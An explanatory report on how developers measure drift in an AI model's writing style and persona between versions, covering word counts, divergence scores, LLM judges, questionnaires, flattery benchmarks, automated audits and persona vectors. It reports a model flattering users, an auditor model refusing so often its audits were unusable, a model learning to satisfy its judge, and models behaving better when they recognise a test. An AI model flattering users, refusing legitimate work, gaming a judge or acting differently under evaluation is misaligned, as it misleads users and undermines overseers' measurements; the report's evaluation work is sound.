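A more serious objection is that relying on testers' unease would delay many good models. Suppose 10 candidates in every 100 have a real fault of character, and that expert testers feel uneasy about 80% of those and about 20% of the sound ones. If their unease alone can stop a launch, the company delays 8 bad models and 18 good ones. Those 26 delays are worthwhile only if a bad release does more than about three times as much harm as a delay. Flattery on the scale of April 2025 surely does that much harm,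 but overuse of semicolons does not. The company can also shorten the delays by letting the testers' unease trigger a week of targeted testing rather than an open-ended hold.

A developer also cannot let every test block a release. If each of a hundred independent tests wrongly fails a sound model 5% of the time, a sound model passes all of them less than 1% of the time. In the case of the Luna update, a strict rule on flattery might have blocked the 7 October version, and a strict rule against any rise in factual errors would have blocked its replacement.

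OpenAI also admits that vibe checks involve "judgment and taste", and the designers who do them are not typical users. The company said in its first statement on GPT-4o that a single default can't suit 500 million people. Lambert raises the possibility that the withdrawn model was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. Many users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5, so some users may be attached to a style that others want blocked.

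Because users' tastes differ, it is reasonable not to hold a release over response length, formatting or warmth, which users can adjust and the developer can correct later. But differences in taste don't justify releasing a model that flatters users or has become less candid. Users need to know when their plan is bad, whatever style they prefer, and they can't switch off a fault they mistake for good advice. For those traits, it seems right to set a limit before the results come in, ideally a maximum decline from the previous version, so that nobody has to weigh a tester's discomfort against a favourable A/B test in the last week before launch.

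## Measuring writing style

A developer must be able to measure style to limit how far it may decline. The developer can count words and punctuation, compute the distance between word distributions, train a classifier, use an LLM judge or pay people to read the texts. Each method compares texts by two versions of a model. Ideally, the texts respond to the same prompts, because a change of subject also changes the vocabulary. Claude Opus 5.5 is a useful test case because two organisations compared its writing with that of Opus 5 within ten days of 5.5's release in September 2026.

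### Counting words and punctuation

The simplest method measures how often a feature occurs in a body of text, such as the number of em dashes per 1,000 words. Arena, which runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, computed 12 such indicators for responses Claude models wrote to its users' prompts in August and September. IT之家's *AI 写作特征减少* (2026) reports that ten of the 12 moved in the direction Arena considers an improvement.

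| Arena's measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Average sentence length (words) | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Average response length (words) | 453 | 481 |

An average Opus 5 response contained about seven em dashes, while Opus 5.5 used about two em dashes in every five responses. Opus 5.5 wrote shorter sentences but longer responses, and Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente* reports that it is the wordiest Opus model in the comparison.

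The second study comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that sells search optimisation and so gains from publicity about AI writing. Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains* reports that Gizmodo advised caution for this reason, though Graphite has put its raw data online. Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI, lo studio di Graphite* explains that Graphite collected articles written by people and published before ChatGPT, then had each model write a new version of each article from only a summary. The comparison that includes Opus 5.5 covers 9,974 topics. Em dashes fell from 2.92 per 1,000 words in Opus 5 to 0.015 in Opus 5.5, or about one in 67,000 words.

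Both studies found that the em dash had nearly vanished, but Arena's rate for Opus 5 is five times Graphite's, and its rate for Opus 5.5 is over fifty times Graphite's. This is probably because the models were writing different things. Graphite used one fixed prompt that produced articles, while Arena's users asked for whatever they liked. Chat responses often contain lists in which a dash separates each term from its explanation. Some users also paste in their own text for editing, and any dashes the model keeps add to its rate. The two organisations may have counted dashes differently as well.

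Another weakness of Arena's comparison is that the two models may have answered rather different prompts, since Opus 5.5 had been out for only four days when Arena posted its results. This could explain a small change, such as the extra 28 words per response, but hardly a 95% fall in em dashes. Graphite avoids this problem by matching topics, but someone who mostly chats with Claude will learn more from Arena's rates.

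A count can also miss a habit that has changed form. *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments* reports that Opus 5 had switched to double hyphens in the comments found in one developer's own logs. A program that counted only em dashes would have recorded the habit as gone.

Grammatical habits are harder to disguise. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) took 12,000 human texts, gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each and compared the models' continuations with what the human had written next. The models used present participial clauses ("Brian, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring") at two to five times the human rate, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*. They used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. The gap was widest for models trained to follow instructions. The models are old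 now, but the method still works because the human author's next passage provides a comparison with the same subject and genre.

### New tics for old

Most counts require someone to decide beforehand what to look for. Graphite instead compared how often models and people used every word, every phrase of two or three words, and every "frame" (a pattern with a gap of up to three words). After discarding rare items, it defined a "tell" as anything a model used at least twice as often as people did. In *AI Tells*, Druck (2026) first applied this method to nine models and found nearly 13,000 tells, 65% of them confined to one company's models.

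Opus 5.5 has 2,548 tells, only 4% fewer than Opus 5, according to the later update to Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026). Many of them are new. Opus 5.5 uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 did, but "is genuinely" only one twenty-sixth as often. "This matters" appears at 116 times the human rate, and the pattern "is more than a _ it" at 98 times. Punto Informatico sees that pattern as a replacement for "It's not X, it's Y", which readers had learned to spot.

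In these articles, Opus 5 used em dashes about as often as human writers did, and Opus 5.5 uses them far less often than they do. Anyone who still treats an em dash as a sign of AI will therefore mostly suspect human writers. Druck told Franzen that he guesses the companies test for particular well-known habits and remove them. This would explain why Graphite's 11 best-known signs of AI writing have become 53% weaker since Opus 4, while the total number of signs has fallen by only a third.

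Arena saw a similar substitution. menow.fr, a French technology site, reports that words such as "perhaps" and "probably" became much more frequent in Opus 5.5. The count can't show whether this is a new tic or greater honesty. Someone would have to check whether the hedged claims were uncertain.

The total number of tells is a crude measure. "This matters", "why _ matters" and "matters most" count as three tells but are arguably one habit. A phrase used at 2.1 times the human rate counts as much as one used at 116 times. A phrase with a high multiple can also be rare. If people write a phrase once in a million words, a model that uses it 116 times as often produces it only once in about 8,600 words. Any two groups of human writers would also have some phrases that one group used twice as often as the other.

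Measurements of AI writing style depend a good deal on the choice of human baseline. *The Economist* had four chatbots write versions of its own articles, which gave it 1.2 million words to compare. In a passage quoted by Gruber (2026), it explains that it also compared the AI texts with writing from three American news organisations and a set of hit novels, to make sure it was not just measuring its own house style. Ai2, a research institute, describes a study in which Chakrabarty's research group measured what share of the rare expressions in top-selling self-published books had already appeared in earlier books. The share for books with a lot of detected AI text was 4.4 percentage points higher than for other self-published bestsellers, but 22.5 points higher than for prize-winning or nominated literature.

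### Distance between word distributions

Graphite also combined all the words into one number, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P be the share of each word in the human texts, Q its share in the model's texts and M the average of the two. The measure takes the KL divergence of each from that average:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "but" and "however". People use them equally often, and a model uses them 70% and 30% of the time. The average is 60% and 40%, so with logarithms to base 2

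KL(P, M) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.029

KL(Q, M) = 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.031

The divergence is half of their sum, or about 0.03 bits. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between the two writers and then shows you one word from the chosen writer's text. You would need 1 bit of information to know for certain who wrote it, and the word gives you 0.03 bits on average. The divergence is 0 when both writers use each word at the same rate and 1 when they share no words. Ordinary KL divergence becomes infinite if the model uses a single word that never occurs in the human texts, but Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite because every word in either collection has a nonzero frequency in the average.

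Graphite's scores of 0.064 for Opus 5 and 0.052 for Opus 5.5 are divergences of this kind. Franzen reports that the scores for OpenAI's models rose instead, from 0.101 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.109 for GPT-6 Astra. These scores depend on the base of the logarithm and on how the software splits text into words, so they can be compared with each other but not necessarily with scores from another study.

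The measure ignores word order and pools all the articles. If half the human writers are chatty and half are formal, a model that writes every article in the same half-chatty manner could closely match their combined word counts. A developer worried about mode collapse would need to measure variety separately.

### Closeness to human writing and quality

Closeness to human word use is not the same as good writing. Randomly shuffling the words within every human article would make the articles unreadable, but their divergence from the originals would be exactly zero. The measure can also count against good writing, because Graphite's human sample consists of web articles and an excellent essayist would probably not match their average. Druck told Franzen that the study did not assess quality.

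Claude's tells provide a less artificial example of the same point. Graphite counted 3,059 tells in Opus 4.6 and 2,666 in Opus 5, yet Kernion, the Anthropic engineer, says Claude's prose declined in the models after Opus 4.6. If he is right, Claude's writing got worse while the number of tells fell.

Arena's count of ten improvements out of 12 also depends on a view of what good writing is. Shorter sentences help someone who is reading instructions on a phone, but a novelist might not want them. Clark and colleagues had a stronger basis for their measure because they counted features that psychologists had linked to slow reading.

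### Classifiers and style embeddings

A classifier is a program that learns to sort texts from labelled examples. To measure drift, a developer can train one on responses from the old and new versions of a model, then test it on responses it has not seen. Accuracy of 50% means the classifier found no difference, while 95% means the style has changed, perhaps in features the developer had not thought to measure.

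Such differences can lie in words that writers hardly notice. Every's *The Science of Why AI Still Can't Write Like You* calls articles, pronouns and other function words the most reliable fingerprint of personal style, although Every sells a writing tool based on this idea. General-purpose models can also pick up on such patterns. The journalist Kelsey Piper tests new models by giving them a passage and asking who wrote it, and Opus 4.7 was the first to get every answer right, according to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026). The columnist Megan McArdle found that Claude needed 1,132 words of her unpublished novel to name her. Both women have published a great deal, so models shouldn't be expected to recognize everyone's writing.

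A classifier can be highly accurate even when the change in style is small or harmless. The em dash alone would separate many Opus 5 chat responses from Opus 5.5 ones, and the developer might learn nothing else from a classifier that relied on it. Differences in length and formatting can have the same effect. The developer can strip out the known differences, cut the texts to equal length and train the classifier again to see what differences remain.

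A style embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, designed so that texts by one author are close together whatever their subject. The developer averages the embeddings of each model version's outputs and checks whether the distance between the two averages is large compared with the usual spread within one version. This measures the size of the drift without training a new classifier for every pair of versions. But the individual numbers have no obvious meaning, and subject matter can affect them, so a model that people have started using for more legal work may appear to have changed its style.

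Measures built on short passages also miss how a longer text is put together, so a story with structural faults could pass a style check on every sentence. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes a preprint by researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind that examined more than 50,000 AI-generated stories. The stories over-explained their themes and tended to have tidy, single-track plots. ChatGPT's stories also had too many dream sequences.

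### The mannered-prose score

A developer can measure a quality that no word list captures by giving an LLM judge a rubric, which is a written description of what to look for and how to score it. The judge then scores each text or picks the better of two. A rubric can also be a set of small questions, such as TTCW's 14 yes-or-no tests of a story's creativity. According to *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), raters agree moderately on each test and strongly on the total.

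Graphite had Claude Opus 5 score articles on 1,000 of the topics from 0 to 100 for "mannered prose", Anthropic's term for metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. Graphite did not tell the model who had written the articles.

| Writer | Mannered-prose score | Word divergence from human articles |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 6.65 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.91 | 0.109 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10.57 | 0.052 |
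| Claude Opus 5 | 16.75 | 0.064 |

Opus 5.5 is closer than Astra to human writers in word choice but further from them in its use of flourishes. The mannered-prose score rose by 19% between Opus 4 and Opus 5, so it also fits users' complaints better than the number of tells does.

Opus 5 graded its own articles, which may have biased the scores. Hiding the writers' names may not have helped much, because Claude can identify some writers from their prose alone. If Opus 5 favours its own style, its score of 16.75 is too low and the real improvement in Opus 5.5 is larger than 37%. If it is unusually good at spotting its own flourishes, the improvement is smaller. It did detect the fault in its own writing, since it gave itself more than twice the human score. A judge from another company or human readers would help settle this, and human readers could also say whether a six-point difference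 is noticeable. If Anthropic used a similar score as a reward in training, the drop partly shows that Opus 5.5 learned to satisfy such a judge.

### How well LLM judges agree with expert readers

In 2023, a rubric-based judge built on GPT-4 reached a promising correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of summaries. Results since then vary widely depending on what the judge assesses.

Some language models are good at rating writing. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) compared two models' ratings of literary texts with the average ratings of two human annotators, who agreed closely with each other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings of originality, fluency, flexibility and elaboration closely matched the humans' ratings, and GPT-4o's matched them less closely.

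Other judges perform very poorly. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a judge had to tell 150 creative story plots from 150 uncreative ones. It identified all the uncreative plots correctly but only three of the creative ones, so its accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing at random. The judge may have been able to rank the plots better than this suggests, since a lower threshold for "creative" would have led it to label more of them creative.

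*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) directly compared how a judge and humans ranked stories written by people. It used Kendall's tau, which measures how often two raters put pairs of texts in the same order. Tau is 1 if they always agree, −1 if they always disagree, and 0 if they agree half the time. The tau between judge and humans was 0.01 for how surprising a story was. Correlations for seven other qualities were statistically significant but weak.

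Low agreement is the judge's fault only if people agree with one another. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked experts to compare pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts picked the same report 58% of the time, while the LLM judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. This seems odd at first, but a simple model explains it. Suppose each expert independently picks the truly better report with probability *p*. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

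p² + (1 − p)² = 0.58

which gives *p* = 0.7. Even a perfect judge would agree with such experts only 70% of the time, so 68% is close to the most anyone could hope for. The study used just ten pairs, however, and the true figure for the judge could plausibly lie anywhere from 54% to 80%. The experts were also choosing between research reports, where prose is only part of what counts.

Experts agreed much more often in *LitReview Arena* (2026), which had them compare literature reviews (surveys of earlier research). Pairs of experts agreed on overall usefulness 86% of the time, so differences in taste can't have affected their choices much. Two LLM judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality tested, even those on which they matched the experts poorly. The paper concludes that both judges favor surface polish and give too little weight to whether the cited literature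 supports the claims. Both judges were open models from 2025, and newer models may do better.

This is a problem for anyone who checks one LLM judge against another. It also makes judges least reliable where developers most need them, because models already write fluently and the doubt is about the other qualities of their writing. None of these studies had professional editors compare prose from two versions of the same model, which is the comparison a developer would want. Until someone does, it seems reasonable to use a judge to flag changes and have people decide whether the changes are improvements.

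### Blind comparison by skilled readers

In a blind comparison, practised readers such as editors or teachers see two responses to the same prompt, without knowing which version of the model wrote each, and pick the better written one. The developer varies the order of the responses because readers may favour one position. The result is the share of comparisons that the new version wins.

Detecting a small difference between two versions takes many comparisons. If the versions are evenly matched, the share of *n* independent comparisons that one of them wins has a standard error of 0.5/√n. That is 5 percentage points for 100 comparisons, so a new version that wins 55% of them may be no better than the old one. With about 400 comparisons, 55% is two standard errors above an even split.

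Hiring expert readers costs very little compared with training a large model. In *iRULER* (2026), a study of tools for revising essays, two expert English tutors were each paid $70.50 to score 60 essays of about 200 to 300 words within a day. At that rate, having one expert read 400 pairs of similar length would cost about $940. The tutors had 24 essays in common, so the researchers could measure how far the two experts agreed before testing how well an LLM judge matched them.

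Skilled readers still disagree about taste, and a developer that uses the same few every time will end up with prose that suits them. Readers who know a model's tics can also guess which version they are reading. Comparing one pair of responses at a time makes repetition hard to notice, because a reader who sees "this matters" once will think nothing of it, although a regular user may see it every day. The developer can give each reader twenty responses from each version, which makes repeated phrases easy to notice but also makes the versions easier to recognise.

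## Measuring persona and character

Two versions of a model can write equally well but differ in how they treat people, so developers have to measure persona and character as well as style. They can ask the model about itself, compare its replies with another model's, test its character in a staged situation, or examine its internal activations.

A measure should be reliable, meaning that repeating it gives the same result, and valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. A measure of character is valid if it predicts conduct. A measure can be reliable without being valid, like a scale that shows 50 kg whoever stands on it.

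### Personality questionnaires

Psychologists often measure personality by asking people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with statements about themselves. The Big Five Inventory, for example, has 44 statements covering openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A model can answer them all in minutes.

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested how consistently language models answer personality questionnaires. Their framework, PERSIST, covers 25 open models and more than two million responses, using the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. They put the questions in 250 orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. In most experiments they also turned off randomness in the models' word choice, so any change in the answers came from the test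 itself.

Reordering the questions alone shifted some scores substantially. Larger models were steadier, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Paraphrasing added variation in models with at least 50 billion parameters, though only four models were that large. Rewriting the statements to suit an AI ("Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects") did not make the answers steadier.

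A Big Five score averages about nine answers, so the effect of a 0.3 deviation in each answer depends on whether the answers move together. The score would vary by only 0.3/√9, or 0.1, if they varied independently, but by the full 0.3 if they all moved together. They may well move together, because the model answered the questions in one conversation and an early answer could influence later ones. Reordering the questions made a difference only when the model could see its earlier answers, so a developer can avoid this problem by starting a new conversation for each question, though sensitivity to wording is harder to avoid.

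Conversation about other topics can also change a model's answers. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal themes and used questionnaires to track whether their identity changed. Among the nine models tested, the larger ones drifted more. But in PERSIST, Tosato and colleagues found that a conversation history made large models steadier and small ones less steady. The two results may not conflict, because the history in PERSIST contained only earlier items from the same questionnaire, while Choi's agents had been talking about subjects such as friendship, regret and death.

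Under fixed conditions, a questionnaire can be extremely reliable. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things assistants do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave each item to every model 30 times, each time in a new conversation, and the results of repeated runs correlated at 0.965 or more. But when he tested the same tendencies with multiple-choice scenarios instead of statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to the first one.

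Contreras then tested validity by having the models answer ordinary prompts and asking 151 people to rate a sample of the replies. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. The ratings were noisy, so even an excellent questionnaire could not have reached 1. The ceiling is

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of ratings)

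The reliability of the ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 across the five traits, which limits the correlation to a maximum of about 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. The average correlation was 0.09, far below that limit. Wordiness had the highest correlation, 0.40, although the models that called themselves wordy hardly wrote more words. Caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, had a correlation of −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. With only 25 models, the figure for any one trait is uncertain, but the 95% interval for the average has an upper limit of 0.18.

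Perhaps the questions were still too general. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task, such as whether they would turn over cards carefully in a gambling game, and then gave them the task. When the question and the task were in the same conversation, the models' answers correlated with their behavior at 0.40 across tests of risk-taking, flattery and honesty, close to the 0.47 typical of people. The strongest correlation between any Big Five trait and behavior on these tasks was only 0.07.

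However, a model that can see its earlier answer may just be staying consistent with it. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link disappeared for flattery. This result is more relevant to real use, because users don't begin by giving their chatbot a questionnaire. A developer might still use a fixed questionnaire as a quick check, since a sudden change in the answers shows that training has altered how the model describes itself, but unchanged answers are not evidence that its character has stayed the same.

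### Comparing replies in pairs

Findeis and colleagues measure what models write instead of what they say about themselves. Their toolkit, Feedback Forensics, compares a target model with a reference model as follows:

1. Both models answer the same prompts.
2. An LLM judge reads each pair of replies in random order and picks the one that shows more of a trait, such as friendliness. It can also answer "both" or "neither".
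3. The program sets aside the pairs where the judge made no choice and counts how often it picked the target's reply in the rest.
4. The program corrects this share for chance and weights it by how often the trait applied.

Pairs make the judge's job easier, because it is simpler to say which of two replies is friendlier than to give each a consistent score. The correction for chance uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what guessing would produce:

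kappa = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

strength = kappa × relevance

Chance is 0.5, because the order of the replies is random, and relevance is the share of all pairs in which the judge made a choice. Suppose the judge finds one reply friendlier for 300 of 500 prompts, so relevance is 0.6. It picks the target's reply in 210 of the 300, or 70%. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.4, and strength is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. A strength of 1 would mean the target was friendlier for every prompt, and −1 that the reference was.

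Without the weighting, rare traits would dominate the results. In the Chatbot Arena data, the judge found one reply more offensive than the other in only 70 of 10,000 pairs. Voters usually preferred the more offensive reply in those pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.74, but the weighting reduces the strength to 0.005.

The program measures what voters reward by replacing the target's reply with the one the voter chose. This produced the earlier scores for structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16). Concision scored −0.09. Acknowledging limitations or uncertainty, which is a useful part of candour, scored −0.05, so the votes count slightly against it.

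Findeis and colleagues also followed three model families over about a year, comparing each model with GPT-4o on 500 prompts. For each of 40 traits, they took the largest difference between any two models in a family. These differences averaged 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Gemini and Claude, so ChatGPT's persona was the least stable.

Part of this instability is a matter of style. Between the chat versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the score for verbosity fell from 0.23 to −0.85, and the score for bold and italic text fell from 0.69 to −0.50. Without verbosity, concision, structured formatting and bold or italic text, the averages drop to roughly 0.17 for ChatGPT, 0.12 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude. ChatGPT still changed most, but by less than in the headline figures. The scores also don't distinguish drift from changes the company wanted. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented users'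 questions far more than GPT-4o did (0.55), while Gemini 3 Pro did so about as often as GPT-4o (−0.03), a change Google may well have intended.

The scores are fairly reliable overall. When Findeis and colleagues replaced their Gemini judge with a Claude one, the two rankings of models on a given trait typically correlated at 0.83, compared with 0.93 when they repeated the analysis with a single judge on resampled data. But scores on some traits changed a great deal. The Gemini judge rated Gemini 2.5 Pro more polite than GPT-4o (0.47), while the Claude judge rated it less polite (−0.22). A developer who sees a surprising change in one trait should therefore check it with a second judge.

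To compare the judge with people, two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs for ten traits without seeing the judge's answers. When both researchers and the judge thought a trait applied, the judge picked the same reply as the humans 88% of the time, as often as the two humans agreed with each other. The researchers found it much harder to agree on whether a trait applied. For politeness, their agreement on this was barely above chance (kappa 0.09). Any error in judging whether a trait applies also affects the trait's measured strength.

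This method observes conduct directly, so it avoids the main weakness of questionnaires. But ordinary prompts rarely test character. A model can only endorse a user's mistake if the user makes one, and the judge found a difference in this respect in only about 5% of the Arena pairs. A model that gave in to the user more than its rival in all of those pairs would still score only 0.05.

### Staging situations that test character

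Behavioural tests create situations that ordinary prompts lack. *FIGS* (2026) tests for flattery in 390 scenarios, each a conversation of several turns with a simulated user. An LLM judge scores each full transcript, and scores of 2 or higher count as failures, which gives each model a fail rate. The scenarios, simulated user and judge stay the same for every new model, so a developer can compare versions.

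Another 110 scenarios test for the opposite fault, a reply that ignores the fear or self-doubt a user has just disclosed. The judge disregards warm words and checks whether the rest of the reply is still addressed to the person who shared that feeling. These scenarios are a sensible addition because, without them, a developer could reduce flattery by making the model cold and see only an improvement.

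With 390 scenarios, a fail rate of 20% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 6 points between two versions could be chance. Comparing the versions scenario by scenario would detect smaller differences.

The judge's mistakes can distort the comparison more than chance does. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on how models use long-term memories, checked its flattery judge against 50 human-labelled replies and found 78% accuracy and a kappa of 0.54. The published figures imply that people failed 31 of the replies and that the judge caught 25 of these. It also wrongly failed five of the 19 acceptable ones. These errors almost cancelled out, so the judge's fail rate was 60% and the human one was 62%. They would not cancel for a model that rarely flatters:

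| True fail rate | Fail rate the judge would report |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 37% |
| 62% | 60% |

If a new version flattered 20% of the time instead of 10%, the rate measured by the judge would rise by only 5 points. A sample of 50 is too small to estimate the judge's error rates precisely, but any judge that sometimes fails good replies will understate such a rise. A developer can estimate these rates from a larger labelled sample and correct for them.

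Two judges can also rank replies alike and still disagree about how bad they are. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score 5,000 replies for flattery, and their scores correlated at 0.95. But for replies from a condition labelled "anti-sycophancy", one judge's average was 0.046 and the other's was 0.146. If a company set a launch limit using one judge and later switched to the other, the same limit would allow a different amount of flattery. Both judges were better at measuring how much a model flatters than at identifying which kind of flattery it uses. They told five types of reply apart with about 58% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%.

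Flattery may be less repeatable than other conduct. Kocielnik and colleagues found that implicit bias was nearly identical across sessions and honesty was partly consistent, but flattery did not reproduce at all. They compared different settings of the same model, so the model's average level of flattery over hundreds of scenarios could still be stable, although a single scenario is very little evidence of that average.

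Wording can also matter. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small open models descriptions of people to imitate and measured how each attribute changed the models' answers. In all six pairs of models they tested, patterns measured with one wording predicted answers under a second wording less well than patterns measured with the second wording. The two sets of patterns had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but these fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 once the researchers removed the average that the patterns shared. High overall similarity between the persona profiles of two model versions could likewise hide changes in particular traits.

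In an automated audit, which is less scripted, one model acts as the auditor and improvises a conversation with the target, and judges score the transcript. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) used a tool called Petri to run audits for flattery, harmful compliance and reward hacking. Some auditors had no extra material, while others had transcripts or a real codebase. The paper's main warning is that what an auditor elicits can depend on the context it has. In the harmful-compliance audits, GPT-5.6 as auditor refused so often that only the results with a real codebase were usable.

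A developer comparing versions therefore has to keep the auditor and its materials the same and run many conversations. The audits had about 20 conversations for each combination of models and materials. With that few, a fault that appears in 30% of conversations could turn up in anywhere from two to ten of the 20 by chance.

A model may behave better in a staged test if it recognises it as one, so the audits also scored how realistic each conversation was and how aware the target seemed of being evaluated. If the target often seemed aware, a good flattery score is weaker evidence of how it usually behaves.

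### Reading traits from activations

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that tracks a trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 for chat models, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it to models that have had only pretraining. For flattery, it works roughly like this:

1. The researcher writes instructions that bring out flattery and opposite ones that suppress it.
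2. The model answers the same prompts under both. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 prompts and five phrasings of each instruction.
3. A judge scores every answer for flattery and coherence, and the researcher discards answers that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction.
4. The researcher records the activations at one layer of the model, averaged over each remaining answer, and subtracts one group's average from the other's.

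flattery vector = average activations with flattery − average activations without it

To read the trait in a new reply, the researcher calculates how far its activations lie along the vector:

reading = (activations · vector) / length of vector

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose a model had only two activations, which average (4, 1) in flattering answers and (1, 1) in the others. The vector is the difference, (3, 0), which has length 3. A new reply with activations (3, 5) has a reading of 3, and one with (1, 5) has a reading of 1. The second activation has no effect because its average was the same in both groups.

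The same calculation can flag training data before the developer trains on it. The developer runs each example answer through the model, takes a reading, and subtracts the reading for the answer the model would have written itself. The subtraction corrects for prompts that produce high readings whatever the answer. If the example answers average 2.5 for flattery and the model's own answers average 1.0, training on the examples will probably make the model more flattering. The developer can then rank the examples by this difference and have people read the highest ones, some of which may contain deserved praise.

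Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, flattering, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. They tested each vector by steering, which means adding it to the model's activations as the model wrote, and a judge scored how much more of the trait appeared. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though not for every trait. The evil vector reached its full effect early, but the humorous one had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished chat model. The researchers found broadly the same pattern in a second model, Apertus 8B.

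This supports the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training selects from personas a model has already learned. It also means a developer can extract a vector once and apply it to all the chat models built on the same pretrained model. However, the vectors kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). A vector from the end of pretraining is therefore the better choice. A model pretrained from scratch would need new vectors, because its activations may not represent a trait in the same direction.

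Persona vectors have better evidence of validity than questionnaires do, because steering with them changes the model's behavior. But steering shows only that moving the model along the vector produces more of the trait, not that every flattering reply has a high reading. To test that, a developer would have to check the readings against replies that people had labelled. The choice of instructions matters too. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried several ways of eliciting each trait, and all gave vectors that worked, but they brought out different sides of the trait. Outsiders can't use the method on ChatGPT or Claude, because the companies don't release the activations.

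### Finding traits that nobody listed

All of these methods require someone to name the trait first. Findeis and colleagues chose their 40 traits from earlier research, online discussion and automated searches. The list includes humour and emoji use, but nobody would have thought to include mentioning goblins.

Other methods look for the traits themselves. Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method by Findeis and others, uses a model to generate principles that could explain why someone preferred one reply to another. It then groups similar principles and tests which ones fit the data. VibeCheck has a model compare batches of replies from two sources and list how they differ, then scores each difference.

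Findeis and colleagues ran both methods and their own toolkit, Feedback Forensics, on 1,000 comparisons, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Both methods found traits missing from the list of 40. Inverse Constitutional AI identified level of detail, and VibeCheck identified completeness and technical complexity. These are fairly modest finds, and the methods were not very repeatable. VibeCheck's trait names for experts' preferences were all different from those for other people's, so the results were hard to compare. Most of Inverse Constitutional AI's principles applied only to particular comparisons. The test may be somewhat unfavourable to these two methods, because the developers of a rival toolkit ran it and used a small judge.

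When the researchers gave VibeCheck ten traits from their own list, the two tools' results matched on whether people favoured the trait in eight cases. The exceptions were verbosity and concision, for which VibeCheck's scores were close to zero, a surprising result because length is easy to count.

A developer can combine the two approaches by using discovery to propose new traits, then adding the good ones to a fixed list and scoring every version on it. The developer should first test the proposed traits on fresh prompts. If a method proposes 400 traits and none is real, about 20 will still pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance.

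Discovery also depends on a trait being common enough to appear in the sample. If a model mentions goblins in one reply out of 1,000, then 1,000 comparisons will contain about one mention, and no judge would call that a trait. Counting every word across millions of replies, as Graphite did with articles, is much better at catching such a habit. But word counts may miss that a model has become slightly less willing to disagree, because the change may not show in any single word. A discovery method will miss it too unless some of the prompts give the model a reason to disagree.

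## Whether persona can change without changing accuracy and safety

If style and persona are separate from what a model knows and how it judges, a developer can change them to suit users, or let them drift, without affecting anything else. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) argue in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that developers implicitly assume this when they treat persona training as a separate goal. The assumption has some support, since the personas that Maiya and colleagues trained into small models barely affected benchmark scores.

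### Models trained to be warm

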